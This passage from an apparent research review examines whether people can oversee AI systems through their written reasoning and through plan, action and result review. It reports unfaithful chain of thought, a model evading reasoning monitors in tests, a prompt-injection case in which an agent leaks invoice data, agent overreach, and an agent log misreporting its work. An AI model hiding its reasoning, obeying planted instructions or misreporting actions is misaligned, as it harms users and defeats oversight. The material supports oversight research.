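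Many systems fall between the two. In subtask delegation, for instance, a language model reads the answers to the steps and writes the conclusion itself. Finding out whether the steps affect the conclusion takes an experiment.

### Altering the reasoning to see if the answer changes

Radhakrishnan and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, ran an influential early experiment of this kind. They used a model closely related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model answered them in three ways:

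- **Free reasoning:** It reasoned step by step in ordinary text, which researchers call chain of thought, and then answered.
- **Sub-questions together:** It wrote and answered sub-questions in one continuous passage.
- **Sub-questions apart:** It answered each sub-question in a separate request that didn't include the original question, then used the collected answers to choose an option.

To test whether the reasoning mattered, the researchers planted a mistake in one step, then had the model rewrite the later steps and give a new answer. If the answer rarely changes, the reasoning probably had little effect on it. In another test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer. The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning, so any drop in accuracy came from an influence the displayed steps left out.

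| Result | Free reasoning | Sub-questions together | Sub-questions apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions separately made the answer depend far more on the displayed steps, but it lowered accuracy by about four points. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so separating the sub-questions lost about two-thirds of the accuracy gained from reasoning.

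Answering the sub-questions separately seems to matter more than the format. When the model answered them all in one passage, the user's suggestion swayed it more than it did under free reasoning, even though the steps look just as orderly on a screen. When each sub-question is sent in its own prompt, that prompt leaves out the suggestion. The suggestion is still included when the model divides the question and when it chooses the final option, which probably explains the remaining loss of nine points.

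Even when the model answered the sub-questions separately, two-thirds of its final answers did not change when its reasoning contained a planted mistake. This doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, since it could have noticed the mistake and corrected it in a later step. The experiment also tested only one model, which is now very old.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to distinguish a model ignoring a mistake from a model repairing it. They took questions that small open models had answered correctly, planted a mistake in one step, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions about general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. The model's ordinary accuracy on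 the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so its answers depended more on the written steps when the task was harder for it.

The type of mistake could have explained the pattern, because the mathematics problems had numerical mistakes and the others had verbal ones. Jia and Mu therefore inserted numerical mistakes into the arithmetic problems from the hard set. Of the resulting answers, 64.5% were wrong, so difficulty seems to be the main cause.

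A wrong step in an easy problem is therefore weak evidence against the answer. Someone who rejected every answer whose steps contained a planted mistake would have rejected a correct answer 96% of the time on school mathematics and 59% of the time on the hard puzzles. A model's own mistakes probably accompany wrong answers more often than planted ones do, because Jia and Mu started only from questions the model could answer. Still, it's mildly encouraging that the steps matter most on hard questions, where people most need help.

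It was hard to tell what happened when the answer stayed right. Jia and Mu had a language model sort these cases, and it classed between 4% and 89% of them as silently ignoring the mistake, depending on how they worded its instructions. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 continuations agreed with each other 97% of the time, and the wording that produced the 89% figure matched their labels best. So Gemma probably ignored most of the mistakes that didn't make its answer wrong.

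Many current systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. Jia and Mu tested one, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and found that it was less likely to give a wrong answer when they planted a mistake in its reasoning. That makes it more reliable, but its answer also depends less on any particular step.

Other researchers have tested whether reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and others, in which reasoning models that had used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. But *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though it covered only one kind of hint and one set of questions. Both results can be true if the models without reasoning training were even less faithful.

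OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But OpenAI still says that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

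These tests involve monitors looking for misbehaviour, so they don't measure how well Astra's reasoning explains an ordinary answer about a car or a court file. But a company has little reason to exaggerate such a problem in its own product. The result also makes it hard to assume that written reasoning will become more trustworthy as models improve.

### Whether the text shows which steps mattered

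Reviewers could cope with some irrelevant steps if they could pick out the important ones. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether important steps can be identified from their wording. They restarted a small model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and recorded the share of runs that reached the same final answer. A step counted as important if it changed that share by more than ten percentage points.

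In one geometry solution, the model wrote a sentence asking whether it had made an error in the problem setup, and later one asking whether its error was in the coordinates of a particular point. The second sentence raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, while the first had no effect, though the two look equally important.

Consequential steps were rare, at about 2% of the total for the smallest model. Du and colleagues trained language models to find them. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better of these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. Reviewers don't know in advance whether the answer is right, so they can't easily use this difference.

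A step can score zero in this test and still be necessary, because the model might produce an equivalent step every time it restarts. The measure is more informative when the overall pattern of scores changes. In 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step. When the researchers added a suggested verdict to the question, that fell to 15%. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the verdict was mostly settled before the reasoning began.

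People do poorly at the related task of identifying which earlier step a later one depends on. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 graduates the reasoning that two models had written for simple mathematics problems. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on the questions where participants agreed most, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

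In one problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the model wrote late in its reasoning that each sprint is 60 metres. Its own earlier instruction to break the problem down step by step mattered for that sentence, rather than the more obvious choice, the earlier sentence that gives the distance. Without the instruction, the model wrote about what to find first.

This example also shows the test's limits, because removing the sentence changed what the model wrote next but may not have changed the answer. Someone checking the arithmetic doesn't need to know why the model wrote what it did. The result matters more to a reviewer who has found an error and wants to know where it came from or what else it affected. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, and four said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions in a long reasoning record.

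Most users have even less to check, because mainstream chatbots often summarise their reasoning or hide parts of it, as Chen and colleagues point out. A summary only describes the written reasoning, and that reasoning may itself be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

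## Reviewing the plans and actions of AI agents step by step

AI agents take actions, such as searching a website, editing a file or sending an email. This removes part of the problem with written reasoning, because a sent email is a fact, whatever led to it. But reviewers often rely on the agent's own account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes someone ordering a pizza and side dishes through an agent that uses a web browser. The person believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the basket, when only two were there.

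Actions are also harder to review than the parts of a claim. Each action changes the situation for the next, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Some are irreversible, such as making a payment or publishing a document. An agent may also take hundreds of actions, far more than most people will read carefully.

A person can review the agent's plan before it starts, approve individual actions as it works, or check the finished result. Someone using an agent to buy museum tickets might change the plan so that the agent uses the museum's own website, approve the payment, and check the date on the tickets. An error that is obvious at one of these points may not be visible at the others.

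### Plans and actions reveal different errors

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review and action approval separately. In the study, 248 crowdworkers supervised an agent built on GPT-3.5 through six everyday tasks in a simulation. In one version, the agent did everything alone. In the others, people could edit its plan, approve or correct each action, or do both. Three of the six initial plans were flawed.

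The table shows how often the final outcome was correct.

| Task | Plan at the start | Agent alone | Person checks actions | Person edits plan | Person does both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
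| Flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages did not differ significantly, but the individual tasks show why one kind of review can't replace the other. The currency task required two trades. The agent's plan put both in a single step, but the system could carry out only one action per step, so one trade never happened. People who could only check actions could not add a step, and none of them succeeded.

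The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have seen from the plan. People who checked the agent's actions got the trip right more than 20% of the time, compared with about 5% for people who didn't.

People also made a correct plan worse by editing it, which is the planning equivalent of a false alarm. The plan for the alarm task was correct from the start, but when people edited it and the agent then carried it out alone, the success rate fell from 95% to 75%.

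Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The published figures imply that people who couldn't edit the plans trusted 87% of the flawed ones and 87% of the sound ones. However, a plan's quality was a poor guide to whether its outcome would be correct. The agent alone almost always failed with the sound plan for Japan and usually succeeded with the flawed credit card plan, so trusting the credit card plan was reasonable.

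Neither editing plans nor checking actions made people's trust significantly more accurate overall. Editing plans raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions raised effort. People also felt less confident about the stages they had worked on.

Newer agents probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a plan still can't show what an agent will choose when it reaches a step. Participants also couldn't change the plan once the agent had started. He et al. suggest letting people revise the plan and the actions together, so that someone who notices a missing step can add it.

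### Editing steps and feeling in control

People like being able to change an agent's steps, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch more errors. Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared Stepwise and Phasewise, the data-analysis tools described earlier, with a chat assistant. Eighteen experienced Python users tried all three on tasks that the AI always got wrong without help.

Across 36 tasks with each tool, participants said they had finished while an error remained 13 times with chat, 10 times with Phasewise and 8 times with Stepwise. These differences were not significant (p = .606), although supporters of decomposition would predict that order. Completion times didn't differ significantly either. Participants felt more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise and found the results easier to verify. Because every task began with a wrong answer, the study couldn't measure how often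 people would have rejected a correct one.

*Cocoa* (2024) presents a tool for researchers who share a plan with an agent, for example to survey the literature on a question. The researcher can edit any step, take it over from the agent, or correct its output and run it again. Sixteen people used Cocoa and a chat assistant on open questions from their own projects. With Cocoa, they edited 28 of 86 steps and reassigned 15. They found Cocoa easier to steer than chat (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), but ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. They spent about a third of the session passively inspecting output when using Cocoa, and more than half when using chat.

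Open research questions rarely have one right answer, so these results don't show whether people caught more errors. Short experiments may also misrepresent how people share work with an agent. In the lab, most participants gave the agent nearly every step, some out of curiosity and some because time was short. The seven who then used Cocoa for a week kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and working out the main idea of a project.

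Dependence between steps also affected which errors people were willing to fix. In Stepwise and Phasewise, changing an early step made the AI regenerate everything after it and discard later corrections. Some participants therefore avoided editing early steps, even when those steps contained the mistake. Several Cocoa users dealt with the dependence between steps by checking each output before letting the agent continue.

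### Approving one action at a time

An action can look harmless and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can find the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier step that filled the file.

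Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median seconds | Workload score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 | 31.6 |
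| Details, user's instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 | 44.3 |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 | 43.0 |

The last screen, the consequence screen, added no facts to the one before it but stated the connection, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. People decided about five seconds faster with this screen than with the log. They also approved fewer harmful requests, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The consequence screen did not help when the violation ran through several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

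As the screens became more informative, people refused more of both the harmful and the legitimate requests. On every screen, they refused harmful requests between five and six times as often as legitimate ones, so a refusal was about equally likely to be justified on any screen. Overall accuracy still rose from 68% to 81%, because half of the requests were harmful and so the additional correct refusals outnumbered the additional mistaken ones.

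Harmful requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and people refused requests at the same rates, they would refuse about 180 legitimate ones for every harmful one they stopped. That might still be worthwhile, since the two mistakes can have very different costs. The earlier condition for useful review, with a as the share of legitimate requests, becomes:

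Catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate > a/(1 − a) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of a harmful action)

In this example, a harmful action would have to do at least 180 times as much harm as a needless refusal, even before counting the reviewer's time. Leaking a client's invoices could easily do that much harm, but overwriting a temporary file wouldn't.

### What approval rates show about attention

People who almost never see a harmful request may stop looking for one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests, and 62% of users had at some point skipped the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell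 commands.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. With a again as the share of legitimate requests:

Share refused = a × false-alarm rate + (1 − a) × catch rate

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. A careful user who catches all of them and needlessly refuses 2% of the rest will refuse about 3% of all requests. Someone who refuses 3% of requests at random will have the same approval rate but catch only 3% of the harmful ones.

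Planting a harmful request can distinguish these two users. Anthropic had an outside company do this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

People at work may well catch more dangerous commands than the testers, who used a special environment and had no files of their own to protect. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product, and it gave no false-alarm rate for the testers. But the catch rate is so low that people at work could triple it and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

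The product change replaced most human approvals with a classifier, an AI system that blocks actions it classifies as risky. It blocked 89% of the same planted commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so asking them to approve whatever passed the classifier would have raised the share of planted commands caught by about half a percentage point. Anthropic doesn't say how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this test. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

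Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than permission requests. That is plausible, since plans are less frequent and easier to understand. However, someone who rejects a plan may have changed their mind about what they want rather than found an error. Frequent edits don't guarantee better plans, either. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, and average plan quality fell slightly.

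Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but intervene more often. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% to about 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

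That may be true, but people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, and experienced users may give it harder tasks. The figures also don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. An interruption can come too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent a message.

### Checking the finished result

Users who review an agent's work only after it finishes are interrupted once instead of dozens of times, but they then have a long record to read and may not know where to look. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened six times and was noticed by only three people.

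The researchers then tried to make the record easier to check. In a controlled study, another 12 people each judged eight finished tasks, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. They had the ordinary record of text and screenshots for every task. For four of the tasks, they also had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence for it.

Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the lists. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions. The whole difference came from two correct answers that people rejected when they had the ordinary record. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the lists, though 12 participants are too few to be sure of that. People who missed an error were more confident in their mistake with the lists, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with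 3.6.

The researchers suggest that the green ticks beside the requirements may have reassured participants. The ticks reflected the agent's own account, so they appeared even where the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement. In the previous study, people also justified accepting wrong answers by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. They judged wrong answers correctly 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the process and 65% of the time when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, but the tasks differed between the two designs.

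### Where to place the checks

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment that compared checking an agent's work at intervals with checking only at the end. People finished sooner when they checked along the way. They saved the most time when the agent made a mistake early, because an early mistake can force the agent to redo everything after it. Most participants agreed that the intermediate checks reduced errors (81%) and saved time (71%), though these opinions don't measure how many errors they caught.

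A simple model shows how far apart the checks should be if the agent can redo any step. Let c be the time a check takes, m the number of steps between checks, p the chance that a step goes wrong, and r the time needed to redo a step. If errors are rare, a mistake falls on average about halfway between two checks, so:

Extra time per step = c/m + p × r × (m + 1)/2

This is smallest when m is about √(2c/(p × r)). If a check takes 30 seconds, redoing a step takes 10 seconds and 1% of steps go wrong, the best interval is about 24 steps. If only one step in 1,000 goes wrong, the interval rises to about 77 steps. The method in *When Should Users Check?* similarly has users confirm less often as the agent becomes more likely to be right.

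The model assumes that people catch every mistake at the next check, which the studies above give little reason to expect. It also doesn't apply to irreversible actions, such as a payment, because a check afterward comes too late.

**Reviewing only consequential actions.** *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a version of this remedy with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second had an AI model review each one. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category, they told the agent to go ahead, ask first or never take such actions. The agent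 took other actions automatically.

The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but people who set rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than people who reviewed every request (20.1 percentage points lower, 95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still saw most of the excessive actions that went through in this group. Of those 148 actions, people approved 133 when asked. Choosing the right moments for review therefore isn't enough if the request doesn't help people see what is wrong. The three designs differed in several ways, so it is hard to say why this group approved more of the excessive actions.

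Someone also has to decide which actions are consequential. Yan built an AI classifier for this, and it agreed with human reviewers about the main effect of 90 of 100 unfamiliar software tools, which were chosen to include difficult cases. The invoice example is harder to classify because the danger depends on the file's history. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and using it to block actions reduced one agent's rate of harmful outcomes from 43.3% to 5.0%.

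Grouping steps into phases gives people fewer things to approve and shows them more of the task at once. Neither Phasewise nor Stepwise was clearly better when the two were compared. Some people felt less overwhelmed when they saw one step at a time, but several disliked not knowing what the AI would do next. A sensible compromise would be to show the whole plan at the start, then pause after each phase and before anything irreversible. None of the experiments described here compared this arrangement with approving every action.

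**Having the agent ask when it is unsure.** An agent can be confidently wrong, as the experiments on subtask delegation showed. Asking about what the user wants is more promising, because the user usually knows the answer and the agent doesn't. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

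Several participants in that study wanted more questions of this kind, preferably all in one interruption. But the agent can't ask all of them at the start, because some choices come up only after it has begun working. For example, the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation.
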